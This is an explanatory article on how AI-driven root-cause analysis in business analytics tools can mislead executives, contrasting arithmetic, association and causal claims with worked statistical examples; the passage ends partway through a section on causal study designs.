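# Automated root-cause analysis and decision metrics in business: how AI-generated insights mislead leaders and how to check them

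## What automated root-cause analysis claims to tell a business leader

Automated root-cause analysis is software that examines data and gives a reason why a metric changed. A metric is a number a business tracks over time, such as revenue or conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase). Business software has long sent alerts when metrics changed, but a human analyst had to find the reason. In newer products, a language-model agent called an AI analyst plans the analysis, runs code on the data and writes up a conclusion, which can reach a manager before any human analyst has looked at it.

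A hypothetical online retailer sells household goods in several countries, and last week it introduced a new mobile checkout in some of them. On Monday, the chief executive opens a message from the company's analytics system. According to the message, revenue fell 8% last week and the new checkout drove the fall. The message gives a confidence of 92% and recommends restoring the old checkout.

The message gives a cause, a confidence level and an action. But the word "drove" can mean more than one thing, and the usefulness of the confidence level and the action depends on which meaning is correct.

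### From the data to the decision

Getting from the retailer's order records to the chief executive's decision takes six steps. Software flags a change in the metric, divides the change among segments such as countries or devices, infers a cause, and writes up the finding in plain language. It then scores the possible responses with a decision metric, a computed number used to rank options or trigger an action. Finally, the chief executive decides what to do.

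Looker, Google's business intelligence product, now automates much of this process. Velusamy (2026), in *Automate data monitoring and root-cause analysis with Looker Agentic Workflows*, announced the feature as a preview in July. A user types a request, such as a weekly watch on return rates, and the agent drafts a plan for the user to review. When the metric crosses the threshold, the agent can run what Google calls a key driver analysis, which looks for the product categories or customer groups behind the change. The agent then sends a summary by Slack or email. According to Google Cloud's *Use agentic workflows to monitor changes in your data*, the user must switch on the key driver analysis and chooses how often Looker checks the data, from every 15 minutes to once a month. Zinsmeister and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Welcome to the agentic BI era with Looker*, promised that the same workflows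 would provide "what's next" recommendations.

Google Cloud describes an agent that picks the fields and filters for a query, while Looker builds and runs the query from definitions that the customer's developers have written. Gemini, Google's language model, can then interpret and summarise the results. The definitions specify what counts as revenue but not why revenue changes, so Gemini's summary can report every figure correctly and still give a wrong reason for them.

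### Three readings of one sentence

"The new mobile checkout drove the fall in revenue." The chief executive could take this sentence in any of three ways.

A root-cause finding may be an arithmetic claim about where a change occurred in the data. In that case, someone has subtracted last week's revenue from the previous week's for each segment and found that most of the drop was in mobile orders in the countries with the new checkout. A segment's contribution is the share of the change that a method assigns to it. Anyone with the order records can repeat the subtraction. The result would be just as true if the checkout worked perfectly and the drop came from a competitor's sale for phone users in those countries.

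The sentence may be an association claim, which states that two quantities vary together. Here it would mean that countries with the new checkout had weaker sales than countries without it. Checking this requires comparing sales across countries and allowing for normal weekly variation.

The sentence may instead be an effect claim, which is about what would change if the business acted differently. In that case, it means that revenue would have been higher with the old checkout.

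Only the effect claim supports the recommendation to restore the old checkout. Doing so takes engineering time and gives up whatever the new checkout was meant to achieve, and the retailer benefits only if the new checkout itself was reducing orders. The arithmetic claim can still help the chief executive decide which country managers to call first. The association claim can help a finance team forecast next week's revenue, provided nobody changes anything in the meantime.

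A leader can't use the 92% until someone establishes which claim it belongs to. A subtraction hardly needs a confidence level unless records are missing. If the figure belongs to the association claim, a high value might mean that the gap between countries is larger than chance would usually produce. If it belongs to the effect claim, it would have to be the probability that the old checkout would have earned more, and nobody can calculate that from a week of sales without assumptions about why some countries received the new checkout and others did not. If the language model simply wrote the number itself, the number deserves even less weight. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the language models of its time as unable to produce reliable estimates of their own uncertainty.

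Vendors switch between the three readings on their pages with little warning. GoodData, another analytics company, lists sample questions for a single tool in its *Key Driver Analysis* documentation. Which campaigns or segments "contributed to" a drop is a question of arithmetic, whether open support tickets are "linked to" customers leaving is one of association, and whether a new app version did "affect" customer satisfaction is one of effect. The procedure in GoodData's *Key Driver Analysis Skill*, an experimental version for its AI assistant, compares a metric between two periods and calculates which dimensions contributed most to the difference. This answers the campaign question but not the app question, though the output may well suggest where to start.

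Google's wording about causes is looser in places. Google Cloud's *The AI.KEY_DRIVERS function* describes a database function that finds segments which "cause statistically significant changes" in a metric. In the page's more modest example, the function finds the locations where sales of a new product were most unexpected after its launch. A location can show a company where to investigate, but it isn't an action the company took and could undo. According to Google Cloud's *Contribution analysis overview*, the output is a set of rows, each containing a segment and its metrics. These rows are the result of arithmetic and a statistical filter. Kuzma and Gella (2026), in *Bringing Conversational Analytics to your entire data ecosystem*, nevertheless say the same function pinpoints "exactly what is driving" unexpected changes. A Google Cloud slide on Looker lists both root-cause analysis and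 correlations under the question "Why?", and recommendations under "What should we do?".

The Looker instructions are also inconsistent on this point. In the introduction, Google Cloud promises insight about why a change occurred, but in the list of settings it promises insight into why the change *may* have occurred. The second wording is safer. None of these pages is evidence of how managers read the output, but a manager who takes "driver" to mean "cause" is only following the vendor's usage.

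### Seeing and doing

Statisticians use different notation for association claims and effect claims. Let X stand for "the shopper saw the new checkout" and Y for "the visit ended in an order". P(Y|X) is the probability of an order among the visits where the shopper saw the new checkout. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of an order if the retailer showed the new checkout on every visit, rather than only observing which visits included it.

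From its order records the retailer can compute

P(order | new checkout) − P(order | old checkout).

To choose between the checkouts it needs

P(order | do(new checkout)) − P(order | do(old checkout)).

These two differences can vary in size and even have opposite signs. Suppose the retailer's managers introduced the new checkout first in countries where demand was already weakening, hoping that a quicker purchase would help. Those countries would have fewer orders per visit whether or not the checkout did any harm. The new checkout might even be winning back some sales, but not enough to offset the fall in demand. The first difference would then be negative and the second positive, and a chief executive who restored the old checkout would lose more sales by acting on a true association.

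The order records in this story are observational data, meaning records of what happened when nobody assigned the actions at random. Managers had reasons for choosing the countries that got the new checkout. Weakening demand is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (which countries have the new checkout) and the outcome (orders).

A causal graph puts such suppositions on paper. It is a diagram whose arrows state which variables directly influence which. The retailer's graph would have these arrows:

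- weakening demand → new checkout
- weakening demand → orders
- new checkout → orders

The dispute is about the last arrow. "Do" means imposing the new checkout everywhere, which erases the first arrow because demand no longer affects who sees the checkout. Leaving out an arrow matters as much as drawing one, since it means assuming there is no direct influence. An AI analyst that sees only the order table can't draw the first arrow with confidence, because the table doesn't record the managers' reasons.

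Taking account of as many factors as possible can introduce errors, because some of them may be colliders. A collider is a factor influenced by two others, and selecting or adjusting on it can create a false association between them. At the retailer, a faulty checkout makes customers complain, and so does a late parcel. Even if the two problems are unrelated, an analyst who studies only the complaints will find that customers with no checkout fault had late parcels unusually often, because something must have made them write in. Checkout faults would therefore appear to go with punctual delivery.

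The direct way to learn P(Y|do(X)) is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who receives an action, so that the groups differ systematically only in that action. The retailer's website could randomly show each mobile visitor, in every country, either the old or the new checkout. Weak demand would then lower orders in both groups alike. Apart from chance error, the order rate among people shown the new checkout estimates the rate the retailer would get by imposing it on all similar visitors. Velusamy says users can open a chat session from the notification and "test hypotheses immediately", but querying the same records further is not a randomised experiment.

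Managers do want a claim about effects. Yu and Zhao, two Tencent researchers, built an agent for managers at a bank and describe it in *4D-ARE* (2026). A regional manager asked why one region had met only 80% of its deposit target. The agent repeated the 80%, added that customer visits were below those of other regions, and advised the team to improve its figures. Yu and Zhao judge this answer accurate but useless. They argue that a manager who asks "why" wants something to act on, so the question is how likely an outcome would be if the manager changed something, P(Y|do(X)). An answer about how likely the outcome is given what was observed, P(Y|X), doesn't answer that question.

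Yu and Zhao are right about the question, and I think most managers would agree, but their model answer needs more support than they give it. It traces the 80% back to weak sales of certain products, then to too few customer visits, then to three new competitors. Each step claims that one thing caused another. These claims come from experts in the business, whose knowledge goes into the agent's instructions. Yu and Zhao concede that experts often cannot explain how they know a cause and will say they "just see the pattern", but a pattern is an association and doesn't establish a cause. Drawing arrows between the items makes the answer more satisfying to read but adds no evidence. Yu and Zhao class what they observed in the deployment as hypotheses for later study.

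A leader who knows why revenue fell last week may still not know what to do next week. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose notation Yu and Zhao use, places another kind of question above those about seeing and doing, namely what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. "Why did revenue fall?" is partly a question of that kind. Even if the new checkout did cause the retailer's missing orders, restoring the old one may not bring them back, because some of the customers may have opened accounts with a rival. The chief executive needs to know what restoring the old checkout would do from now on.

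### Overreliance and its opposite

Overreliance is accepting an AI output when it is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting good advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* traces both ideas to 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation and argued that either can spoil the result. Overreliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude. A chief executive may distrust an analytics system and still approve its recommendation because time is short.

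Researchers define appropriate reliance on AI in slightly different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) says people rely appropriately when they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, even though they will score well. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead compares the AI's advice with what the person would have come up with alone. This comparison is often more practical for a business, because the chief executive has to respond to the fall in revenue with or without the software, and a diagnosis that is frequently wrong may still be better than a director's hunch.

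Under-reliance also costs money. If the new checkout is rejecting valid cards, and the chief executive dismisses the warning because last month's was a false alarm, the retailer continues to lose orders it could have kept. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, lists over-reliance and under-reliance as one entry and notes that the damage grows with the importance of the decision. Over-reliance is not always the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams passed up correct advice at a higher rate than they abandoned correct answers because of wrong advice. The finding is a reason to watch for both errors, but it is a poor guide to how often executives make each one, because the study's questions had known answers and the retailer's does not.

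A leader can make both errors in response to a single message from automated root-cause analysis. The chief executive over-relies on it if she takes a correct subtraction as proof that the old checkout would earn more. She under-relies on it if she learns that the causal sentence was unfounded and also rejects the subtraction, which had correctly shown where the money was lost. She may never discover either error. Once she has restored the old checkout everywhere, nobody will see what the new one would have sold.

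## Flagging a change in a metric and dividing it among segments and components

Revenue changes every week, so automated root-cause analysis must first establish that a fall is larger than usual. It then divides the fall among segments, such as countries, or among components, such as price and units sold. Mixpanel, whose software tracks how people use websites and apps, explains how its product does this. The company launched its root-cause agent in May 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Mixpanel Introduces Mixpanel AI for Always-On Product Intelligence* (2026).

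A user starts the agent by selecting a value on a chart, following the link in an alert or asking in a chat. In its documentation, Mixpanel describes a baseline window that ends just before the flagged value. The window covers about 14 days for daily data, nine weeks for weekly data and six months for monthly data, or the whole chart if the chart shows a longer period. The agent calculates

z = (flagged value − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

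where the standard deviation measures how widely the baseline values spread around their average. Mixpanel treats a value two or more standard deviations from the average as a real anomaly. A further check compares like with like, such as a Monday with earlier Mondays, so that the normal weekly pattern doesn't set off an alarm.

A language model then picks the properties for breaking the metric down, such as country, device or marketing channel. It spreads its picks over several kinds of possible cause, including data quality, and adds any properties that the customer has asked it to prioritise. The agent runs the breakdowns and calculates, for each segment,

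contribution = change in the segment / change in the whole metric.

If a metric falls by 500 and one country accounts for 400 of that, the country's contribution is 80%. The agent then reports a likely cause, a confidence level and suggested next steps.

Mixpanel states that the AI assigns the confidence level (High, Medium or Low) rather than calculating it. The level reflects the z-score and how cleanly a single segment explains the change. Both concern the size and location of the change, so a High level can support an arithmetic claim but not an effect claim. On its marketing page, however, Mixpanel calls a high-confidence result from one clear segment "worth acting on".

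According to the documentation, the agent also doesn't yet consider experiments or annotations (notes that staff attach to dates on a chart), which a human analyst would look for first. If the hypothetical retailer had shown the new checkout to a random half of its visitors, and someone had noted a payment outage on Thursday, the agent would write its explanation without using either fact.

### How often ordinary variation sets off an alarm

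Suppose nothing has happened to a metric and its daily values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the company knows the true average and spread, the probability that a day's value lies at least two standard deviations from the average is

P(|Z| ≥ 2) ≈ 4.6%,

or about one day in 22. With a 14-day baseline, the company has only estimates of the average and the spread, and the probability rises to

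P(|t₁₃| ≥ 2/√(1 + 1/14)) ≈ 7.5%.

Here t₁₃ is Student's t distribution with 13 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in the spread, and the square root allows for the uncertainty in the average. Shorter baselines are worse, with the same calculation giving about 9% for nine weekly values and 12% for six monthly ones. Executives tend to see weekly and monthly figures.

*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that covers more than 130 metrics. A company that applied Mixpanel's threshold to 130 independent metrics every day would expect about six false alarms a day if it knew each metric's spread, and nearly ten if it estimated the spread from 14 days. Even if it knew the spread, only about one day in 400 would pass without a false alarm. Real metrics aren't independent. Orders and revenue,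 for example, move together. This makes false alarms arrive in clusters, though their average number stays the same, and a manager may mistake a cluster for several separate signs of the same problem.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Suppose two of the 130 metrics have shifted, each by three standard deviations. With a known spread and a threshold of 2, the company has an 84% chance of catching each shift, so it expects 1.7 true alarms and 5.8 false ones, which means fewer than one alarm in four is real. A threshold of 3.55 would cut the chance of any false alarm that day to about 5%, but the chance of catching each real shift would drop to 29%. A threshold of 2 is reasonable for deciding where to look, but it doesn't support the claim on Mixpanel's marketing page that the agent confirms a change is real.

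The user's choice of data point adds to the problem. Mixpanel instructs users to hover over a point that looks unexpected and launch the analysis from there. On a chart of 30 ordinary days, there is about a 75% chance that at least one is at least two standard deviations from the mean. A user who picks the most unusual-looking day and tests it will therefore usually find an anomaly, even when nothing has changed.

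The test can also miss a real fall. Suppose the retailer normally takes 100,000 on each weekday and 160,000 on each weekend day. Over 14 days the average is about 117,000 and the standard deviation is about 28,000, mostly because weekend sales are higher. If revenue drops to 70,000 on a Tuesday, the retailer has lost 30% of its normal Tuesday sales, but z is only −1.7. Mixpanel describes its weekday comparison as a way to prevent false alarms, which doesn't help with a missed fall, and a 14-day window contains only two earlier Tuesdays to compare with.

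Even a correct alarm can mislead a leader about what happens next. An unusually bad day is often the result of a real problem and bad luck together, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat itself. The next day therefore tends to be closer to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For a normally distributed metric with a stable average,

expected next value = average + r × (flagged value − average),

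where r is the correlation between one day and the next. With r = 0.3, a day that was 2.5 standard deviations below average is followed, on average, by one only 0.75 below. Most of the shortfall disappears without anyone doing anything. If the chief executive restores the old checkout on the evening of the worst day, she will probably see a recovery, and she would probably have seen it anyway.

### Finding the segments behind a change

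Once the software has flagged a fall, it looks for the segments responsible. A weakness of Mixpanel's contribution formula is that a large segment can have a large contribution without behaving unusually. Suppose revenue falls by 8% in every country where the retailer sells, and one country provides 80% of revenue. That country's contribution is 80%, which makes the problem look specific to that country even though revenue fell at the same rate everywhere.

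The percentages also become hard to interpret when gains and losses nearly cancel. If revenue falls by 60,000 in one country and rises by 50,000 in another, the total falls by 10,000. The first country then accounts for 600% of the fall and the second for −500%. Both figures are correct, but an executive who reads "600% of the fall" may be more alarmed than a fall of 10,000 warrants.

BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, offers a measure that deals with the uniform fall. Its contribution analysis compares a test set of data, such as this month, with a control set, such as last month. Google Cloud's *The ML.GET_INSIGHTS function* defines an "unexpected difference" as follows:

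expected value = segment's old value × (new total of all other segments / old total of all other segments)

unexpected difference = segment's new value − expected value.

When every country falls by 8%, the unexpected difference is zero for all of them. Google Cloud gives an example using liquor sales in Iowa, which rose from $216.8 million in the first half of 2024 to $230.4 million in the second. Sales of products from Sazerac, a drinks company, rose by $1.4 million, but the unexpected difference was −$0.9 million because the rest of the market grew faster. Sales in Des Moines fell by $1.2 million and were $3.3 million below the expected value.

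But BigQuery ranks its results by the size of the plain difference, so large segments still tend to come first. The rows also overlap. In the Iowa example, products from the drinks company Diageo gained $6.9 million, temporary and specialty packages gained $5.8 million, and Diageo's temporary and specialty packages gained $3.4 million. These figures add up to $16.1 million, more than the total increase of $13.6 million, because the last group is part of both of the others. A manager can't add such rows or assign them to different teams as separate problems.

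The result also depends on which periods are compared. Sales of the specialty packages more than doubled from the first half of the year to the second. If many of them were gift sets, Christmas would explain much of the increase, and a comparison with the second half of 2023 would have shown a smaller increase.

Google Cloud describes the segments as statistically significant, but the listed output contains no p-value or margin of error. The documented filter removes segments by size, and by default it keeps only those that make up at least 10% of the total in one of the two periods. Suppose a fault in the retailer's new checkout blocks every order from one phone model, which used to bring in 4% of revenue. The lost orders would account for half of an 8% fall in revenue, but the default setting would leave the phone model out of the results. The fall would still appear under mobile orders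 as a whole, where the cause would be much harder to see.

The key influencers chart in Power BI, Microsoft's reporting software, shows which factors are associated with an outcome. It compares customers who had the outcome with those who didn't, whether or not anything has changed recently. Microsoft's *Create key influencers visualizations* explains that the software fits a logistic regression for categories, or a linear regression for numbers, to a sample of 10,000 data points. It keeps a factor if the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that an association at least this strong would appear less than 5% of the time if there were none. In Microsoft's example, 14.9% of customers in the "consumer" role gave a cloud service a low rating, compared with 5.8% of customers in other roles.

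Managers shouldn't read these factors as causes, even though Microsoft says they "drive" a metric, and Microsoft's own examples show why. In one, customers with more support tickets are much more likely to give low ratings. A company that hid its contact form would get fewer tickets without getting better ratings. The results also depend on which fields the user includes. Microsoft explains that the number of bedrooms may appear to raise house prices, but may no longer count as an influencer once the user adds the size of the house. Size is a confounder here, and the regression can only adjust for confounders that someone has put into it, so bedrooms would remain an influencer if nobody had recorded size.

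All these products search many segments or factors, and a search that wide will find apparent patterns even in random data. Suppose the retailer sells in 8 countries, on 3 types of device and through 5 marketing channels. A segment can specify a value for each of these or leave it open, which gives 9 × 4 × 6 − 1 = 215 segments. If nothing has changed and an analyst tests each segment at the 5% level, about 11 will appear to have changed. The largest fall is also likely to be partly due to chance, so sales in that segment will probably recover somewhat whatever the retailer does.

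Mixpanel narrows the search by letting a language model choose the breakdowns, but users can skew that choice. If a marketing team tells the agent to check campaigns first every time, it may find campaign explanations for problems that began elsewhere. Users can also reject a result and rerun the analysis with an instruction such as "try looking at plan type instead". This is sensible when the user has information the agent lacks, but it also lets someone rerun the analysis until they get an answer they like. Mixpanel links every earlier version from a menu at the top of the results, so a chief executive can check how many explanations came before the one in the presentation.

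### Splitting a metric into its components

Analysts can also divide a change among the quantities that make up a metric. Revenue is the number of units sold, n, multiplied by the average price, P. Zhou and colleagues at Amazon give the usual way of splitting a change in revenue, where 0 marks the old period and 1 the new one:

change in revenue = (n₁ − n₀) × P₁ + (P₁ − P₀) × n₀.

The first part is the contribution of units and the second is the contribution of price. Suppose the retailer raises the price of a lamp from 10 to 12, and sales fall from 1,000 lamps to 800. Revenue falls from 10,000 to 9,600. The formula gives −200 × 12 = −2,400 for units and 2 × 1,000 = +2,000 for price, which add up to the actual change of −400.

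A manager would probably conclude that the price rise earned 2,000 and that a separate problem with demand cost 2,400. But customers may have bought fewer lamps because the price went up. If the price rise caused the whole fall in units, it accounts for the full −400 and there is no separate problem with demand. The formula gives the same answer whether or not the price rise caused the fall, because the records of the two periods are identical either way.

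Even without this complication, the split depends on a convention. The usual formula changes the price first, at the old number of units, and then changes the units at the new price. Changing the units first gives different contributions:

| Way of splitting the −400 | Price | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Price changes first | +2,000 | −2,400 |
| Units change first | +1,600 | −2,000 |
| Average of the two orders | +1,800 | −2,200 |
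| Price rise caused the whole fall in units | −400 | 0 |

The third row contains the Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, devised them to share the winnings of a group among its members. The method adds the members one at a time and records how much the total changes as each one joins. Because the answer depends on who is already there, it repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. With m components, the Shapley value of component i is

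φᵢ = (1/m!) × sum over all m! orders of [total with i added − total just before i].

In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this method at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and list its attractive properties. The Shapley values add up exactly to the change. A component that never makes a difference gets zero, and two components that always make the same difference get equal amounts. If one total is the sum of two others, each component's value for that total is the sum of its values for the other two. No other additive method has all these properties. They make the division fair, but they don't require it to reflect what caused the change. The bottom row of the table shows how far the division can differ from the actual causes.

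### When every segment improves and the total falls

Conversion rates need a different formula because a company's overall rate is a weighted average. Let pₖ be channel k's share of visits and yₖ its conversion rate. The overall rate is y = Σ pₖyₖ, and the Amazon researchers split a change in it as

change in y = Σ (pₖ,₁ − pₖ,₀) × (yₖ,₀ − y₀) + Σ (yₖ,₁ − yₖ,₀) × pₖ,₁.

The first sum is the effect of changing shares, often called a mix effect. The second is the effect of changing rates. Suppose the retailer gets its visits from email and from social media:

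| | Old share of visits | New share of visits | Old conversion | New conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 50% | 30% | 10% | 11% |
| Social media | 50% | 70% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 6% | 5.05% |

Both channels convert better than before, but the overall rate falls by 0.95 percentage points. The mix effect is −0.8 points for each channel, or −1.6 in total. The rate effects are +0.3 for email and +0.35 for social media, or +0.65 in total. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. An executive who saw only the total might order a redesign of product pages that were working better than before.

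The formula attributes the change to the mix but doesn't show whether it is bad for the business. If the retailer had 20,000 visits in both periods, orders fell from 1,200 to 1,010, and someone should find out what happened to the email visits. But if visits rose from 12,000 to 20,000 because a social media campaign brought in 8,000 more, the shares and conversion rates would be the same as in the first case, while orders would have risen from 720 to 1,010.

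Shapley-type methods can make this kind of result harder to interpret. For ratios, BigQuery uses Aumann-Shapley values, which are calculated by moving all the components gradually from their old values to their new ones and adding up each component's effect along the way. With 20,000 visits in both periods, this calculation attributes about −0.6 points to email and about −0.4 to social media. Email ranks as the main source of the fall even though its conversion rate rose, because it has a high conversion rate and now brings fewer visits.

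The Ant Group researchers found the same pattern in real data. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.5% of the men who applied to its six largest graduate departments and 30.4% of the women, although four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. The researchers divided the 14.2-point gap using Aumann-Shapley values. Department A had the largest negative contribution, −6.8 points, even though it admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones. Its contribution was negative because its admission rate was high and few women had applied.

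Zhou and colleagues explain this and warn that a reader might wrongly conclude that Department A is the most biased. The share-and-rate formula gives a clearer result from the same table, attributing −14.3 points to where women applied and +0.1 to differences in admission rates within departments. Neither calculation can establish why women and men applied to different departments, or whether each department treated equally qualified applicants alike. The Ant Group team warns in general terms against reading attribution as causation, but it also calls application patterns "the primary cause of the disparity", which a decomposition cannot show.

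Better arithmetic can still help to find the right segment. The same team studied 135 real incidents in which too many viewers of an online video service had playback problems. Experienced operators had already identified the segments at fault, such as a type of device or an internet provider. The researchers replaced the scoring step in five existing search methods with their Shapley calculations. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported segments that are correct with the share of faulty segments that the method finds, and has a maximum of 1. Every method improved, one from 0.04 to 0.37, but the best score was only about 0.51. The researchers were testing their own technique, and the task was only to find where each problem was.

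### Amazon's comparison of three methods

In a study presented at a workshop in August 2026, Zhou and colleagues at Amazon tried to deal with the problem in the lamp example. They compared three methods.

A metric tree applies the formulas for products and weighted averages repeatedly. Revenue splits into units and price, price splits into the prices of discounted and full-price goods, and so on. At each level, the calculation scales the contributions so that they add up to the change in revenue. This takes about a second and gives results that managers can follow. However, it treats price and units as independent, and if a metric doesn't change, everything below it gets a contribution of zero, even when two large movements have cancelled out.

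The causal-graph method starts from a graph showing which metrics affect which others, with an arrow from price to units, for example. It estimates how each metric depended on its causes in the old period and in the new one. It then replaces the old relationships with the new ones, one at a time, in every possible order. The average effect of each replacement across all the orders is its Shapley value. Dominik Janzing and Patrick Blöbaum, two of the Amazon authors, helped develop this method in 2021.

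The combined method, which is the new proposal, keeps the metric tree and adds a few arrows to it. From the old period's data, it estimates how many units the company would have sold at the new price if nothing else had changed. If f₀(P₁) is that number, the contribution of units in the simplest version is

(n₁ − f₀(P₁)) × P₁,

and price gets the rest.

Suppose the old data show that raising the price to 12 would have reduced lamp sales from 1,000 to 900, and that weaker demand explains the other 100 lost sales. The combined method gives −100 × 12 = −1,200 for weaker demand and +800 for price. If weaker demand would also have reduced sales by 100 at the old price, the causal-graph method gives −1,100 for weaker demand and +700 for price. The ordinary tree gives −2,400 for units and +2,000 for price. Adding the arrow from price to units changes the answer far more here than switching between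 the two causal methods does.

Zhou and colleagues applied the metric tree and the causal-graph method to two years of sales data for two of the site's vendors and got conflicting results. For one vendor, the methods swapped the contributions of page views and conversion rate. For the other, the tree ranked conversion rate as the second most important cause of the change in revenue, but the causal-graph method did not identify it as a cause. A manager at the first vendor would have been told to work on traffic or on the product pages, depending on which method the company's software used. The researchers acknowledge that these results did not show which method to trust, so they turned to simulated data, where they could set the true causes themselves.

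In the main simulation, price influenced page views, and both influenced the conversion rate. The researchers changed price and page views and gave each method 100 observations per period. The causal-graph method ranked the two true causes correctly but got their sizes slightly wrong, even with 1,000 observations. The metric tree failed to find the right causes. With only 30 observations, about a month of daily data, the causal-graph method failed as well, and a chief executive asking about last week would have far less data than that. In the real data, monthly comparisons were so variable that the researchers used only yearly ones.

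The causal-graph method also failed when the researchers gave it a wrong graph. It picked out more false causes than the simple tree did when some arrows were reversed. Both methods produced wrong results when arrows were missing, and a standard software check did not reject the faulty graph. A causal-graph method can therefore be less accurate than plain arithmetic if its graph is wrong, and users can't detect the problem from the output alone.

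The combined method did well in a further set of simulations with only price, units and revenue. When price alone had changed, the ordinary tree wrongly identified units as the cause, while both causal methods came close to the truth. When price and units had both changed, the combined method came closest. Each method has its own requirements:

| Method | What must be true for a causal reading | Data and speed |
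|---|---|---|
| Metric tree | The components don't influence one another, and the metric splits exactly into them | Two totals per metric; about a second |
| Causal graph with Shapley values | Every arrow is right and no important confounder is missing | At least a quarter of daily data; minutes for 30 to 40 metrics |
| Combined method | The added arrows are right and give a single causal order, and the old data correctly show how one component affects the other | A month of daily data may be enough; about a second |

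The requirement about the old data is hard to meet. If the retailer used to raise lamp prices when demand was already strong, its records would understate how much price rises reduce sales. If it had never charged more than 10, the estimate of sales at 12 would be an extrapolation. The fastest version of the combined method also assumes that customers respond to price the same way in both periods.

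The Amazon researchers designed the combined method, tested it themselves and now use it in their company. The simulations in which only price changed are good evidence against the ordinary tree, because any reasonable definition would make price the cause. The advantage over Shapley values is less convincing, because the researchers define the true contribution of units as the effect of changing units after price has changed, which is exactly what the combined method estimates. They argue that Shapley values average over both orders even though one is impossible, because price comes before units in the graph. But demand for lamps could easily have weakened without a price rise, and an executive might reasonably want to know the effect of that alone. The simulations also always gave the combined method the correct arrow, so they don't show how badly it performs with a wrong one.

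In everyday use, Amazon's system covers more than 130 metrics. For the yearly comparison in the paper, the researchers added only two kinds of arrow, from price to units and from page views to conversion rate, because they considered these well supported by business knowledge. The calculation took 1.6 seconds, about 400 times faster than the causal-graph method. The researchers call the attribution more accurate, but nobody knows the true causes of that vendor's change in revenue, so this example can show that the method is faster but not that it is more accurate.

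## Estimating causes from records of past business activity

The Amazon researchers based the arrows in their graph on knowledge of the business, not on the sales data. Every method that estimates an effect from observational data needs outside knowledge of this kind, because a company's records never include what the same customers would have done if the company had acted differently.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) separates causal analysis into two steps, identification and estimation. Identification means showing that the available data can reveal an effect under stated assumptions. Estimation means calculating the size of that effect and its margin of error. Software can often automate estimation, but a mistake in identification produces a precise number that isn't the effect the manager asked about.

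### An email that appears to work

Suppose the hypothetical retailer has 1,000 loyal customers and 1,000 occasional ones. The marketing team emails an offer to 800 of the loyal customers and 200 of the occasional ones. In both groups, the email makes no difference to the share who buy, which is 30% of loyal customers and 10% of occasional ones.

| | Emailed | Of whom bought | Not emailed | Of whom bought |
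|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Occasional | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All customers | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

An automated report could correctly show that emailed customers bought at nearly twice the rate of other customers, even though the email had no effect on purchases. Loyalty is a confounder in this example because it influenced both who got the email and who bought.

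The gap of 12 percentage points disappears when an analyst compares customers within each group. To get one figure for the whole customer base, the analyst weights each group by its share of all customers:

P(buys | do(email)) = 30% × 0.5 + 10% × 0.5 = 20%.

The same calculation without the email also gives 20%. The bottom row of the table is misleading because loyal customers make up 80% of the emailed group but only 20% of the group that wasn't emailed.

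If the retailer never recorded loyalty, the analyst has only the bottom row. An email that caused purchases to rise from 14% to 26% would produce the same row, so the analyst cannot tell the two situations apart by any calculation.

If loyalty is recorded inaccurately, controlling for it removes less of the gap than a manager might expect. Suppose the loyalty label is wrong for one customer in five, at random. Comparing customers with the same label then reduces the gap only from 12 points to 8.8, yet the result could still appear in the report as "controlled for loyalty".

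### Four designs and what each one assumes

Comparing customers within groups is called adjustment. It works only if, among customers who look the same in the records, who got the action is unrelated to how they would have behaved without it. Every group must also include some customers who got the action and some who did not.

Companies estimate the return on advertising with marketing-mix models, which relate sales to spending on each channel while adjusting for other influences. Google's *Paid search modeling*, part of the documentation for its Meridian modelling software, explains that advertisers often spend more when demand is stronger. Google warns that a model can overestimate the effect of paid search if it doesn't adjust for the number of searches for the product, which reflects that demand.

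The assumption usually fails because nobody recorded one of the reasons for the action. *How Search Engine Advertising Affects Sales over Time* (2020) found signs of such unrecorded reasons in real advertising data, and ignoring them would have made the estimated effect of spending too high. The estimate can also be too low. *Valid and Unobtrusive Measurement of Returns to Advertising through Asymmetric Budget Split* (2022) points out that an advertiser with a performance target may set a higher budget when she expects each unit of spending to achieve little.

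Difference-in-differences doesn't require the groups to be alike, only that they would have changed by the same amount. It suits the retailer's checkout, which reached some countries and not others. Suppose conversion fell from 5.0% to 4.4% in the countries with the new checkout and from 4.2% to 4.0% elsewhere. The estimate is

(4.4 − 5.0) − (4.0 − 4.2) = −0.4 percentage points.

The key assumption, parallel trends, is that conversion in the first group of countries would also have fallen by 0.2 points without the new checkout. This assumption probably fails if managers chose those countries because demand there was weakening. If conversion there would have fallen by 0.7 points under the old checkout, the new one raised it by 0.1 points, and the estimate has the wrong sign.

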